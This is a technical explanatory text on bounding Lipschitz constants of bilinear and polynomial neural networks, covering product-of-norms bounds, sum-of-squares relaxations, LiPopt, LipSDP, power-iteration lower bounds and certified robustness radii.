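In this example, the parts that cancel come from the antisymmetric half of the layer's matrix M. The bilinear tensor B leaves out that half, so any bound computed from B avoids this error. Flattening and sum-of-squares methods can both start from B.

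### Different weights for the same function

Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the product bound depends on how the weights represent the function. In the example network, we can exchange the two factors of the third product, so that W picks out (x₁, x₂, x₁) and V picks out (x₂, x₃, x₃), and the outputs stay the same. Each matrix then uses one input twice, which raises its norm to √2 and the bound from 2 to 4. Of the eight ways to assign the factors of the three products to W and V, the two cyclic ones give a bound of 2 and the other six give 4.

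Rescaling the weights can make the bound arbitrarily loose. If we multiply the first row of W and the first row of V by 10 and divide the first column of P by 100, the function stays the same, but W and V now have norm 10. The norm of P is still 1 because its other two columns have not changed, so the bound is 200.

| Weights for the example network | Product bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic assignment | 2 | 1.73 |
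| Factors of the third product exchanged | 4 | 3.46 |
| Factors exchanged, then the best rescaling | 3.24 | 2.80 |
| Cyclic assignment, first hidden unit rescaled by 10 | 200 | 173 |

We can also use this freedom to lower the bound by searching for the scales that minimize it. With the poor assignment, the best scales reduce the bound from 4 to 3.24, and exchanging the factors back reduces it to 2. No rescaling of the cyclic assignment gives less than 2.

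Another remedy is to bound each hidden unit separately. With pₐ for column a of P and θₐ for the angle between wₐ and vₐ, adding up the exact constants of the units gives

L ≤ Σₐ ‖pₐ‖ ‖wₐ‖ ‖vₐ‖ (1 + |cos θₐ|).

Rescaling or exchanging factors does not change this sum. For the example network it equals 3, which is a tighter bound than the poor assignment gives and a looser one than the good assignment gives. For the layer with 250,000 products it equals 250,000, because it is computed as if all units peak together. Both formulas are valid upper bounds, so we can compute both and keep the smaller.

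### How depth compounds the error

In a stack of bilinear layers, an error in one layer inflates the bound in two ways. It raises the estimate of how much that layer stretches changes in its input. It also raises the estimate of how long the layer's outputs can be, which matters because the next layer's Lipschitz constant is proportional to the length of its inputs.

Let Bᵢ be the bilinear tensor of layer i. A unit input leaves the first layer with length at most ‖B₁‖. Over a ball of that radius, the second layer has constant 2‖B₁‖‖B₂‖. Multiplying by the first layer's constant 2‖B₁‖ gives 4‖B₁‖²‖B₂‖ for two layers. In general, for ℓ layers,

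L ≤ 2^ℓ · ‖B₁‖^(2^(ℓ−1)) · ‖B₂‖^(2^(ℓ−2)) ⋯ ‖B_ℓ‖.

The exponents add up to 2^ℓ − 1, so overestimating each ‖Bᵢ‖ by a factor c multiplies this bound by c^(2^ℓ−1). For ordinary layers, whose constants don't depend on the size of their inputs, the factor is only c^ℓ.

| Layers | Ordinary layers, c = 1.5 | Bilinear layers, c = 1.5 | Example network stacked, c = √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
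| 2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 17 | 47 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 438 | 3,788 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 288,000 | 25 million |

The last column shows how loose the product bound actually is for the stacked example network. Its most sensitive input, (1, 1, 1)/√3, produces an output in the same direction, so every layer receives the input it is most sensitive to. Multiplying the exact layer constants therefore gives the exact constant of the stack, which is 0.770 for two layers, while the product of matrix norms gives 4.

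Errors in early layers loosen the bound most. In a stack of four bilinear layers, overestimating only the last layer's norm by a factor of 1.5 raises the bound by a factor of 1.5, while the same error in the first layer raises it by a factor of 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. A method for estimating layer norms that takes more computation is therefore best used on the first layer. Errors also compound in CCP networks. Each norm appears only once in their bound, but a network of degree 16 has 16 factor matrices, about as many as the 15 layer norms (counting exponents) in the bound for four stacked bilinear layers.

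The product of layer constants can be loose even when each constant is exact, because a layer may depend little on the directions that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer outputs (x₁², x₂²/10) and the second squares the second entry. Each layer's tensor has norm 1, so each layer has Lipschitz constant 2 on the unit ball, and the product bound is 4. The composed network computes x₂⁴/100, whose Lipschitz constant on the unit ball is 0.04.

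We can tighten the bound by multiplying the output matrix P of one layer into the matrices W and V of the next before taking norms, since there is no nonlinearity between them. In this example the merged matrices are both (0, 0.1), and the bound becomes 2 · 2 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.04, which is exact. Merging also removes any dependence on how the weights are split between P and the next layer. Without merging, doubling one row of P and halving the matching columns of the next W and V leaves the function unchanged but can raise the bound. If this doubles the norm of P while other columns keep the norms of W and V unchanged, a two-layer bound becomes four times as large, because it counts the norm of P twice.

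In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) tested the product bound on ReLU networks that approximate x², for which they could compute the exact constant. The bound grew exponentially with the number of layers. A single squared unit computes x² exactly, and its product bound on [−1, 1] is 2, the true constant. Pintore and Després also tested 1,000 small random ReLU networks in the ℓ∞ norm. The largest Jacobian norm over all on/off patterns of the neurons, which is an upper bound on the constant, averaged 14% of the product bound.

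One of their alternatives replaces every weight with its absolute value and multiplies the matrices together before taking the norm. On the x² networks, this bound grew linearly or exponentially depending on how the weights represented the function. The same replacement works for polynomial networks of degree d without biases, over the cube with entries between −1 and 1. Applying the one-run shortcut for non-negative networks then gives an upper bound on the original ℓ∞ constant, because each coefficient of the new polynomial is at least as large as the absolute value of the original coefficient. This bound is never larger than the product-of-norms bound in the ℓ∞ norm. Rescaling hidden units does not affect it, and only weights of opposite sign can make it loose.

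### What the evidence from ordinary networks implies

The product of layer norms is often very loose in published measurements. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the bound was too large by factors of 10² to more than 10²⁰. The paper argues that much of this looseness comes from avoidable features of the networks rather than from multiplying norms as such.

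Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best scale of each hidden neuron lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, without changing the function the network computes. A semidefinite program called ECLipsE gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. The network's true constant is unknown, so 17.88 may also be loose, and the comparison covers only one small network. They report that the remaining gap nearly vanishes in other cases, such as training with an adaptive optimizer.

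Rescaling should help bilinear layers at least as much as ReLU layers, because each bilinear unit has two adjustable scales, one for its row of W and one for its row of V, and the two rows can also be swapped. A ReLU neuron has only one adjustable scale, which must be positive.

Semidefinite programs of this type do not carry over so easily, because they rely on the slope of ReLU lying between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. If the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, the constant is at most μ. If the slope lies between −1 and 1, the best general bound is μ + λ, which is just the sum of the two terms' constants. A squared unit whose argument ranges from −R to R has slopes from −2R to 2R, so it belongs to the second case.

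Dead neurons, another cause of looseness they describe, have no direct counterpart in polynomial networks. Their example applies ReLU(1000x), multiplies the result by −1000 and applies ReLU again. The second ReLU's input is never positive, so the output is always zero, although the product bound is a million. A polynomial unit cannot be flat over a whole region unless it is constant, so only exact cancellation can produce such an extreme case.

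In a ReLU network, biases determine where the neurons' slopes add up or cancel, but the product bound remains valid without them. In a polynomial network, biases also change how steep a unit can be. For example, (x + b)² has Lipschitz constant 2(1 + |b|) on [−1, 1], so a bound that left out b would be invalid.

### Designing and training for the product bound

A tighter estimate does not by itself make a network robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) points out that ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the inputs, so certificates may stay small even when the constant is known accurately. It recommends building networks whose constants are known in advance and training them for large margins. Such networks are usually built from layers with constant at most 1. This approach works at moderate scale. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*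 (2025) trains transformers with up to 145 million parameters under enforced bounds, and one with a Lipschitz constant below 10 reaches 21% accuracy on internet text.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is a good quantity to constrain if the network is designed for it. They replace each hidden value x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The derivative of this pair always has length 1, so it never vanishes and the activation adds no looseness to the bound. This activation also lets the network absorb biases into its weight matrices. During training they add the product bound to the loss as a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight until the bound meets its target.

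On MNIST, they compared this network with four architectures that enforce bounds derived from semidefinite programming, using ten target bounds between 10 and 100. Their network had the lowest training loss at the seven larger targets, and at a target of 100 its loss was 2.5 times lower than the best competitor's. At the three smallest targets, one of the four did better. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the differences in training loss had little practical effect on this easy task.

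They also trained a ReLU network with the same penalty, which helps separate the effect of the penalty from that of the new activation. At a target of 100, this network too had a lower training loss than all four competitors, but at a target of 10 its loss was about eleven times that of the best competitor. The penalty alone therefore works well when the target is loose, but the new activation is also needed when the target is tight.

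The penalty also works for polynomial networks, since their product bound is just as easy to differentiate, and Zhu and colleagues constrain the same matrix norms during training. The activation does not carry over, because the product of two hidden values a and b has a gradient of length √(a² + b²), which changes with the input and is zero when both values are zero.

Requiring every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 would also fail for a deep bilinear stack. Over the unit ball, this rule requires ‖Bᵢ‖ ≤ ½. Each layer then shrinks its inputs, and later layers are less sensitive to shorter inputs. After four layers the constant is at most 16 · (½)¹⁵ = 1/2,048, so the network is almost flat.

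A better target is ‖P‖‖W‖‖V‖ = 1 in every layer. This keeps every hidden vector inside the unit ball and makes the stack's product bound equal to its degree, 2^ℓ. A chain of single squared units attains this bound, because x^(2^ℓ) has slope 2^ℓ at x = 1. For one layer, the bound is also exact if the hidden units are squares of perpendicular unit directions and the columns of P are perpendicular. Kuang and colleagues tested no polynomial networks, so their results do not show how much these restrictions would reduce accuracy.

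## How does polynomial optimization tighten the bound?

Products of layer norms are loose because they measure each weight matrix separately. Polynomial optimization works with the network's polynomial as a whole. For a bilinear layer without biases, the Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius R is 2R√m, where m is the answer to this problem:

maximize ‖f(x)‖² = Σₖ (xᵀBₖx)² subject to ‖x‖² = 1.

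For a network with biases, we can instead maximize uᵀJ(x)t over unit vectors u and t and over inputs with ‖x‖² ≤ R². In both cases the objective and the constraints are polynomials. Solving such problems exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is an upper bound on the true maximum.

### Flattening

The cheapest relaxation reshapes the bilinear tensor B into a matrix. Write the entries of each slice Bₖ in one long row, and stack the rows into a matrix B_flat with one row per output and n² columns for n inputs. If we write out the matrix xxᵀ as a vector in the same order, then

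f(x) = B_flat · vec(xxᵀ).

For a unit input x, the vector vec(xxᵀ) has length 1, so the output's length is at most the operator norm ‖B_flat‖. This gives L ≤ 2R‖B_flat‖.

In the example network f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁), each slice has two nonzero entries, both ½, and no two slices have nonzero entries in the same position. The rows of B_flat are therefore perpendicular and have length 1/√2, so its norm is 1/√2 and the bound over the unit ball is √2 ≈ 1.414. The true constant is 1.155, and the product of layer norms gives 2. For the layer with 250,000 products, whose true constant is 1, flattening also gives 1.414, while the product of layer norms gives 1,000.

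We never need to store the tensor to compute this bound. The squared norm of B_flat is the largest eigenvalue of PGPᵀ, where

G = ½ [(WWᵀ) ⊙ (VVᵀ) + (WVᵀ) ⊙ (VWᵀ)]

has one row and one column per hidden unit. Because the bound depends only on B, rescaling hidden units or exchanging their factors does not change it.

Flattening is loose because it allows any vector of length 1 in place of vec(xxᵀ). The matrix that maximizes the bound may not have the form xxᵀ for any x. In the example, one maximizer is a multiple of B₁, which has rank two, whereas xxᵀ always has rank one.

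### A certificate made of squares

A number c is an upper bound on ‖f(x)‖² over the unit sphere exactly when c‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² is never negative. One way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares. For the example network, the flattening bound corresponds to c = ½ and the identity

½‖x‖⁴ − (x₁²x₂² + x₂²x₃² + x₃²x₁²) = ½(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴).

The right side is at least 1/6 everywhere on the sphere, so c is larger than necessary by 1/6. A different set of squares removes all of this slack:

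⅓‖x‖⁴ − (x₁²x₂² + x₂²x₃² + x₃²x₁²) = (1/6)[(x₁² − x₂²)² + (x₂² − x₃²)² + (x₃² − x₁²)²].

We can check this by expanding both sides. Since ‖x‖⁴ is the sum of the xᵢ⁴ plus twice the sum of the products xᵢ²xⱼ², the left side equals ⅓(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴) − ⅓(x₁²x₂² + x₂²x₃² + x₃²x₁²). On the right, each xᵢ⁴ appears in two of the three squares, so its coefficient is 2/6 = ⅓. Each product xᵢ²xⱼ² appears in one square with coefficient −2, so its coefficient is −2/6 = −⅓. The two sides agree, so ‖f(x)‖² is at most 1/3 on the unit sphere, and L ≤ 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. Running the network on (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives a matching lower bound, so L is exactly 2/√3.

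A computer finds such identities by semidefinite programming. Let z(x) be the list of all products of two inputs. The program looks for the smallest c and a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that

c‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² = z(x)ᵀ Q z(x).

Matching the coefficients on the two sides gives linear equations in c and the entries of Q. Any such Q factors as AᵀA, so the right side is ‖Az(x)‖², a sum of squares. The program can improve on flattening because many matrices Q describe the same polynomial. For example, x₁²x₂² is both the square of x₁x₂ and the product of x₁² and x₂². Flattening uses only the first form, but the certificate above needs the second.

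Solvers work with rounded numbers, so the smallest eigenvalue of the computed Q may be slightly negative, say −η. Raising c by η corrects for this, because z(x)ᵀz(x) is at most ‖x‖⁴. Errors in the matched coefficients need a similar small correction.

For inputs on a sphere, *Better Agnostic Clustering Via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (2017) defines sum-of-squares proofs more generally, letting the difference between the bound and the polynomial also include any multiple of ‖x‖² − 1 up to a fixed degree. This is allowed because ‖x‖² − 1 is zero on the sphere. Networks with biases need this form because their polynomials mix terms of different degrees. A similar method works on cubes, where *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) shows that the ∞→1 norm of a flattened tensor gives a sum-of-squares proof from the constraints xᵢ² ≤ 1.

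### When the first level is not enough

David Hilbert proved in 1888 that every non-negative homogeneous polynomial of degree four in three variables is a sum of squares. The program above is therefore exact for every bilinear layer with at most three inputs and no biases. With more inputs, its bound can be loose.

A network with five inputs arranged in a pentagon, and one output for the product of each neighbouring pair, has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 over the unit ball, because the largest clique in the pentagon is a single edge. The smallest c that the program can certify is ½(1 − 1/√5) ≈ 0.276, while the true maximum is ¼. This c gives a bound of 1.051. Flattening gives 1.414 here too.

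We can close the gap by multiplying the expression by ‖x‖² before looking for squares. This does not change its sign, but it allows squares of cubic polynomials. Pablo Parrilo showed in 2000 that the pentagon's polynomial with c = ¼ then becomes a sum of squares. Multiplying by higher powers of ‖x‖² gives a sequence of programs, the sum-of-squares hierarchy, whose bounds never get worse and converge to the true maximum. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, note that for almost all polynomial problems the hierarchy reaches the exact answer after finitely many levels, but they give no general limit on how many a particular problem needs.

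### The size of the program

At level r of the hierarchy, the matrices for a problem with n variables have about C(n + r, r) rows (Magron and Wang, *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, 2022), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A small greyscale image with 784 inputs gives 307,720 products of two inputs, so the first useful matrix Q has that many rows. Storing it at ordinary precision takes about 760 gigabytes, and matching coefficients adds 15.9 billion equations. At the next level, which uses cubic polynomials, the matrix has about 80.6 million rows.

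A layer with few hidden units can require much less computation, because its output depends only on the part of x in the space spanned by the rows of W and V. With ten hidden units, this space has at most 20 dimensions, no matter how many pixels the input has. Rotating the inputs and dropping the unused directions leaves the constant over the ball unchanged and reduces Q to 210 rows with 8,855 equations, which ordinary solvers can handle.

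Symmetry and missing terms reduce the size further. In the example network, flipping the sign of any input leaves ‖f(x)‖² unchanged. This symmetry splits the six-row matrix Q into a 3 × 3 block for the squares x₁², x₂² and x₃² and three single entries. Magron and Wang call this kind of structure "term sparsity". They also describe "correlative sparsity", where each variable interacts with only a few others.

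### Keeping hidden units as variables

In a stack of two bilinear layers, ‖f(x)‖² has degree eight. If we write it as a polynomial in 784 inputs, the first sum-of-squares program needs a matrix with 15.9 billion rows. Substituting one layer into the next also hides that each layer depends only on the previous one.

It is better to treat the hidden values as variables and the layers as constraints. If aᵢ and cᵢ are the two linear functions that layer i multiplies, the constraint is hᵢ = Pᵢ(aᵢ ⊙ cᵢ), which is quadratic at any depth. For networks with biases, we also follow a small change t₀ in the input through the layers:

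tᵢ = Pᵢ((Wᵢtᵢ₋₁) ⊙ cᵢ + aᵢ ⊙ (Vᵢtᵢ₋₁)).

The Lipschitz constant of an ℓ-layer network is then the largest length of t_ℓ over all inputs in the domain and all unit vectors t₀. Each equation involves only two neighbouring layers.

*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses this chain structure to split one large semidefinite constraint into several small ones. A network with ten inputs and ten hidden layers of ten values each has 110 variables. A single matrix for all products of up to two variables has 6,216 rows. If each matrix covers only two neighbouring layers, ten matrices with 231 rows each are enough.

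The relaxation also needs explicit limits on the hidden values, which could otherwise grow without bound because the program enforces hᵢ = Pᵢ(aᵢ ⊙ cᵢ) only approximately. Newton and Papachristodoulou computed such limits by passing intervals through the network before solving. They tested networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations and bounded the range of the outputs, not the Lipschitz constant. Their constraints only approximate sigmoid and tanh, but those for a bilinear layer are exact.

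### How tight the bounds are on random tensors

For a trained network, nobody knows the true constant, so it is hard to tell how loose a relaxation is. Random tensors are a useful test because probability theory gives the size of their norm. *Tensor principal component analysis via sum-of-squares proofs* (Hopkins, Shi and Steurer, 2015) compares the true norm of an n × n × n tensor, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1, to the bound that degree-four sum-of-squares proofs can certify. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

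| Quantity | Growth | At n = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| True spectral norm | √n | 28 |
| Degree-four sum of squares | n^(3/4) | 148 |
| Flattening | n | 784 |

The gain over flattening comes from the choice between different matrices for the same polynomial. With X = xxᵀ, the squared output length of a bilinear layer is both Σₖ ⟨Bₖ, X⟩², the form behind flattening, and

Σₖ ⟨X, BₖXBₖ⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. For random slices, the largest eigenvalue of the first form is of order n². The second form describes the map X ↦ Σₖ BₖXBₖ, in which terms with random signs largely cancel. Apart from the direction of the identity matrix, its eigenvalues are only of order n^(3/2), and taking the square root gives n^(3/4). The identity direction does little harm, because X always has trace 1 and its component in that direction is therefore fixed.

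On the example network, this calculation already gives the exact constant. We can write X = I/3 + Y, where Y has trace zero and squared length 2/3. The identity part contributes 1/6. The largest eigenvalue of the map on matrices with trace zero is ¼, so Y contributes at most ¼ · 2/3 = 1/6, which brings the total to 1/3.

Computing one eigenvalue of such a map is much faster than solving a semidefinite program. Hopkins and colleagues give a certification algorithm that runs in about n⁴ steps, compared with the n³ steps needed to read the tensor. They also give a faster algorithm that finds a signal hidden in the noise but does not certify a bound.

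They also prove that degree-four proofs cannot give a bound much below n^(3/4). They construct a "pseudo-expectation", a rule that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most four as if it were averaging over points on the sphere. Like a real average, it gives every square a non-negative value, but it gives the random polynomial a value of about n^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. No c below this value can have a degree-four certificate, because applying the rule to both sides would give a negative number on the left and a non-negative one on the right.

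Raising the degree of a sum-of-squares program tightens the bound slowly. For random four-way tensors, whose true norm is of order √n, flattening gives a bound of order n, and Hopkins and colleagues find that degree-four sum of squares does no better. *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (2016) constructs larger matrices whose eigenvalues give tighter bounds. According to *High-dimensional estimation via sum-of-squares proofs* (2018), these matrices certify a bound of about n/√k in time n^O(k), and a sum-of-squares program of degree 4k does at least as well. Halving the bound therefore requires quadrupling k, which also quadruples the exponent in the running time.

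Algorithms outside the hierarchy seem to face the same limits. Kothari and Xu (2025), in *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, study how to detect a hidden direction in a random tensor. A tensor with a strong signal has a large norm, so no valid certificate can show that its norm is small. A method that certified a small norm for pure noise could therefore also detect a hidden signal. In time n^O(ℓ), their algorithm detects signals whose norm in a three-way tensor is of order n^(3/4)/ℓ^(1/4). Halving this threshold requires making ℓ 16 times larger. They report that lower bounds for several restricted types of algorithm suggest that only logarithmic improvements are possible. This agrees with the conditional result of Tang and colleagues, whose factor of n^(1/4) is the ratio of n^(3/4) to √n.

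A trained layer may be easier to bound than pure noise, because its tensor is built from a limited number of hidden units. *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms* (2015) considers sums of m random terms a ⊗ a ⊗ a, which correspond to squared hidden units with the same input and output weights. If m is well below n^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for n = 784 inputs, degree-12 sum-of-squares proofs certify with high probability that the norm is at most 1 + 1/log n, close to the true value of about 1. A degree-12 program for 784 inputs would need a matrix with more than 300 trillion rows, so the result shows that good certificates exist but gives no practical way to find them.

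### LiPopt

*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduces LiPopt, the best-known application of polynomial optimization to Lipschitz constants. LiPopt handles networks with smooth activations such as ELU, which resembles ReLU with a rounded corner. The derivative of ELU lies between 0 and 1 but is not a polynomial, so LiPopt replaces the derivative at each hidden neuron with a new variable s between 0 and 1. The network's gradient is then a polynomial in these variables, and maximizing its norm gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

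LiPopt bounds the maximum with linear programming instead of sums of squares. It rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1, then writes the bound minus the polynomial as a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of products of the terms xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ. These products are non-negative on the cube, so the difference is too. Linear programs are easier to solve than semidefinite programs of the same size, but they fit smooth maxima poorly. For example, x(1 − x) has its maximum of ¼ at x = ½. The square (x − ½)² proves this bound exactly, while products of degree two prove only a bound of ½ and products of degree ten prove 0.278. No finite degree reaches ¼, because the difference would then have to be zero at x = ½, where every product is positive.

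The linear programs also grow quickly with the degree. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, they have about 1.5 million coefficients at degree two and 930 million at degree three. LiPopt reduces this number by using only products of variables that are connected in the network, which works best when most weights are zero.

Latorre and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten digits with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. For the score of the digit 8 and the ℓ∞ norm, they obtained these values:

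| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at 50,000 sampled inputs | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree four | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree three | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product of layer norms | 691.5 |

The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so degree four determines it to within 5%.

### The semidefinite hierarchy of Chen and colleagues

LiPopt lets the variables that represent ReLU derivatives take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the input. Chen and colleagues removed this part of the approximation by describing the derivative u at an input z exactly with polynomial constraints. The constraint u(u − 1) = 0 forces u to be 0 or 1, and (u − ½)z ≥ 0 makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

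The second level of the semidefinite hierarchy is too large for realistic networks. The usual sparsity methods don't reduce it enough because each ReLU depends on every input. A compromise called HR-2 uses one small, low-degree matrix for all variables and adds second-level matrices only for pairs of closely related variables.

On a random, fully connected network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, HR-2 gave an upper bound of 2.68 in about 10 seconds, and degree-three LiPopt gave 4.68 in 71 seconds. The sampled lower bound was 1.86. When each neuron had only about 20 connections, degree-four LiPopt gave a slightly tighter bound than HR-2, 1.43 against 1.45, but took 128 seconds instead of 3.

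They also tested a trained digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, again in the ℓ∞ norm. Degree-three LiPopt ran out of memory. The next table compares HR-2 with Shor's relaxation, the first level of the hierarchy.

| Inputs covered | Sampled lower bound | Shor's relaxation | HR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 of the origin | 9.69 | 17.85 (48 minutes) | 14.56 (3.4 hours) |
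| Within 0.1 of one input | 8.20 | 16.07 (70 minutes) | 12.70 (5.7 hours) |

Over the larger domain, the upper bound is 50% above the lower bound, a much wider gap than in LiPopt's test on the pruned network.

A polynomial network does not need the extra variables for activation derivatives, because the derivative of z² is 2z, which is already a polynomial in the input. Replacing it with a free variable would lose information. For example, we can write x₁x₂ as ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]. On the unit ball, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each reach √2 in absolute value, but not at the same input. If we let the derivatives of the two squares vary independently, the best bound is √2 instead of the true constant 1.

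### Why LipSDP fits polynomials badly

LipSDP is the standard semidefinite method for Euclidean Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks. It starts from a range of slopes [α, β] for the activation φ, as Luo and colleagues describe. If a neuron's input changes by Δz and its output by Δφ, then

(Δφ − αΔz)(βΔz − Δφ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight, adds the results, and chooses the weights that give the smallest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) notes in a footnote that the original version also allowed weights linking different neurons, but that the lemma used to justify these was wrong.

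Expanding the inequality gives

(α + β)ΔzΔφ − αβ(Δz)² − (Δφ)² ≥ 0.

For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, and the first term expresses that the output never moves in the opposite direction to the input. For a squared unit with an argument between −r and r, α = −2r and β = 2r, so the first term vanishes, as the general matrix form in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) shows. The remaining constraint, |Δφ| ≤ 2r|Δz|, limits the size of the output change but not its direction.

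For one hidden layer f(x) = Pφ(Wx) of such units, LipSDP then reduces to

L ≤ 2r · min ‖PD⁻¹‖ ‖DW‖,

where D ranges over diagonal matrices with positive entries. This is the product bound after the best rescaling of the hidden units. Written as two squared units, x₁x₂ gets the bound √2, the same as with independent derivative variables.

Pauli, Havens and colleagues found a similar loss of tightness for MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of numbers. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but rewriting it with ReLUs and applying LipSDP gives a bound of √2. They recovered the correct value by adding inequalities designed for sorting. Nobody appears to have published comparable inequalities for products of two hidden values.

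Polynomials also require a bounded domain, but LipSDP normally covers all inputs. Latorre and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to incorporate information about a smaller domain. For a stack of bilinear layers, we would first have to bound the arguments of every unit, and any error in those bounds would carry over into the slopes.

### Newer methods and the missing test

Recent work has mostly made these methods faster for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) processes a network one layer at a time. It supports convolutions, pooling, residual connections and several kinds of activation, but lists no layer that multiplies hidden values. *HiQ-Lip* (2025) turns the problem for ReLU networks into a search over binary variables and runs it on an Ising machine, a device that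 looks for low-energy states. It reports twice LiPopt's speed and tighter estimates on networks with 256 hidden neurons. However, a heuristic search can miss the maximum and return a value that is too small, so it cannot replace a certificate.

Two papers bound the slopes of learned polynomial or rational functions directly from their coefficients. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) does this for single-input units, using sums of the coefficients' absolute values and the size of the input range. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) divides the domain into small boxes, rewrites the polynomial around the center of each box, and adds up the largest possible size of each term.

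Dividing the domain into boxes tightens the bound by accounting for some of the cancellation between terms that a single sum of absolute values ignores. For (2/3)x³ − x on [−1, 1], whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the bound falls from 3 with one box to 2 with two boxes and 1.25 with four. The method works well in two dimensions, where *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* applies it, but halving each side of a 784-dimensional cube gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

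No published study appears to have tested sum-of-squares relaxations, LiPopt or its successors on a trained polynomial network. The evidence for their accuracy comes from random tensors and from networks with ordinary activations. Testing them on a trained polynomial network would be practical for a layer with about ten hidden units, and the eigenvalue method for random tensors should work for much wider layers.

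### Lower bounds from alternating power iteration

Random inputs give poor lower bounds in high dimensions. For the single output x₁² with 784 inputs, the Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is 2. The largest gradient norm among 50,000 random unit inputs is typically about 0.3, because a random direction has a small component along x₁.

Alternating power iteration searches more efficiently. It maximizes Σₖ uₖxᵀBₖy over three unit vectors by improving one at a time:

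1. Hold u and y fixed and replace x with Σₖ uₖBₖy, scaled to length 1.
2. Hold u and x fixed and replace y with Σₖ uₖBₖx, scaled to length 1.
3. Hold x and y fixed and replace u with the vector whose entries are xᵀBₖy, scaled to length 1.

Each step finds the best choice for one vector, so the value never decreases. Twice the value is always a lower bound on the constant. Backpropagation can compute Σₖ uₖBₖy without forming the tensor, because this sum is half the gradient of uᵀf at y.

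For the example network, starting with x = y = (3, 2, 1)/√14 and u in the direction of f(x) gives a lower bound of exactly 1. One round of the three steps raises it to 1.119, and a second round raises it to 1.147. The sum-of-squares certificate gives an upper bound of 1.155, so after two rounds we know the constant to within 1% without the exact calculation.

The search can also get stuck. Starting from x = y = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the third input stays at zero and the lower bound stays at 1. Repeating the search from many random starting points reduces this risk, but it does not prove that the best value found is the maximum. Tang and colleagues distinguish "lower certificates", which come with a specific input, from "upper certificates", such as sum-of-squares bounds. *Sum-of-squares meets square loss* (2019) proves that the relaxation is exact for tensors built from perpendicular vectors, so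 the best lower bound equals the upper bound. It also notes that power iteration finds the components of these tensors.

For the pentagon layer, the search finds the true constant 1 and the degree-four relaxation gives 1.051, so the error is entirely in the upper bound. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the lower bound of 9.69 came from random sampling, and a proper search might have raised it. Since a search takes far less computation than the next level of the hierarchy, it makes sense to improve the lower bound first. The semidefinite solution includes a matrix of estimated averages of the products xᵢxⱼ, whose leading eigenvector is often a good starting point for the search. If that matrix has rank one, its eigenvector is a worst input, and running the network on it confirms that the upper bound is exact.

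## What can be certified from the weights alone?

We can bound a Lipschitz constant using only the weights and an input domain. Guaranteeing that a particular prediction will not change also requires the margin at that input, which we get by running the network once.

### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives an input x the label c. For each rival label j, let mⱼ(x) = f_c(x) − fⱼ(x) be the margin, and let Lⱼ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of mⱼ over the domain. For any other input x′ in the domain,

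mⱼ(x′) ≥ mⱼ(x) − Lⱼ‖x′ − x‖.

The right side is positive as long as ‖x′ − x‖ is smaller than mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The label therefore cannot change within the certified radius

r = the smallest value of mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ over all rivals j.

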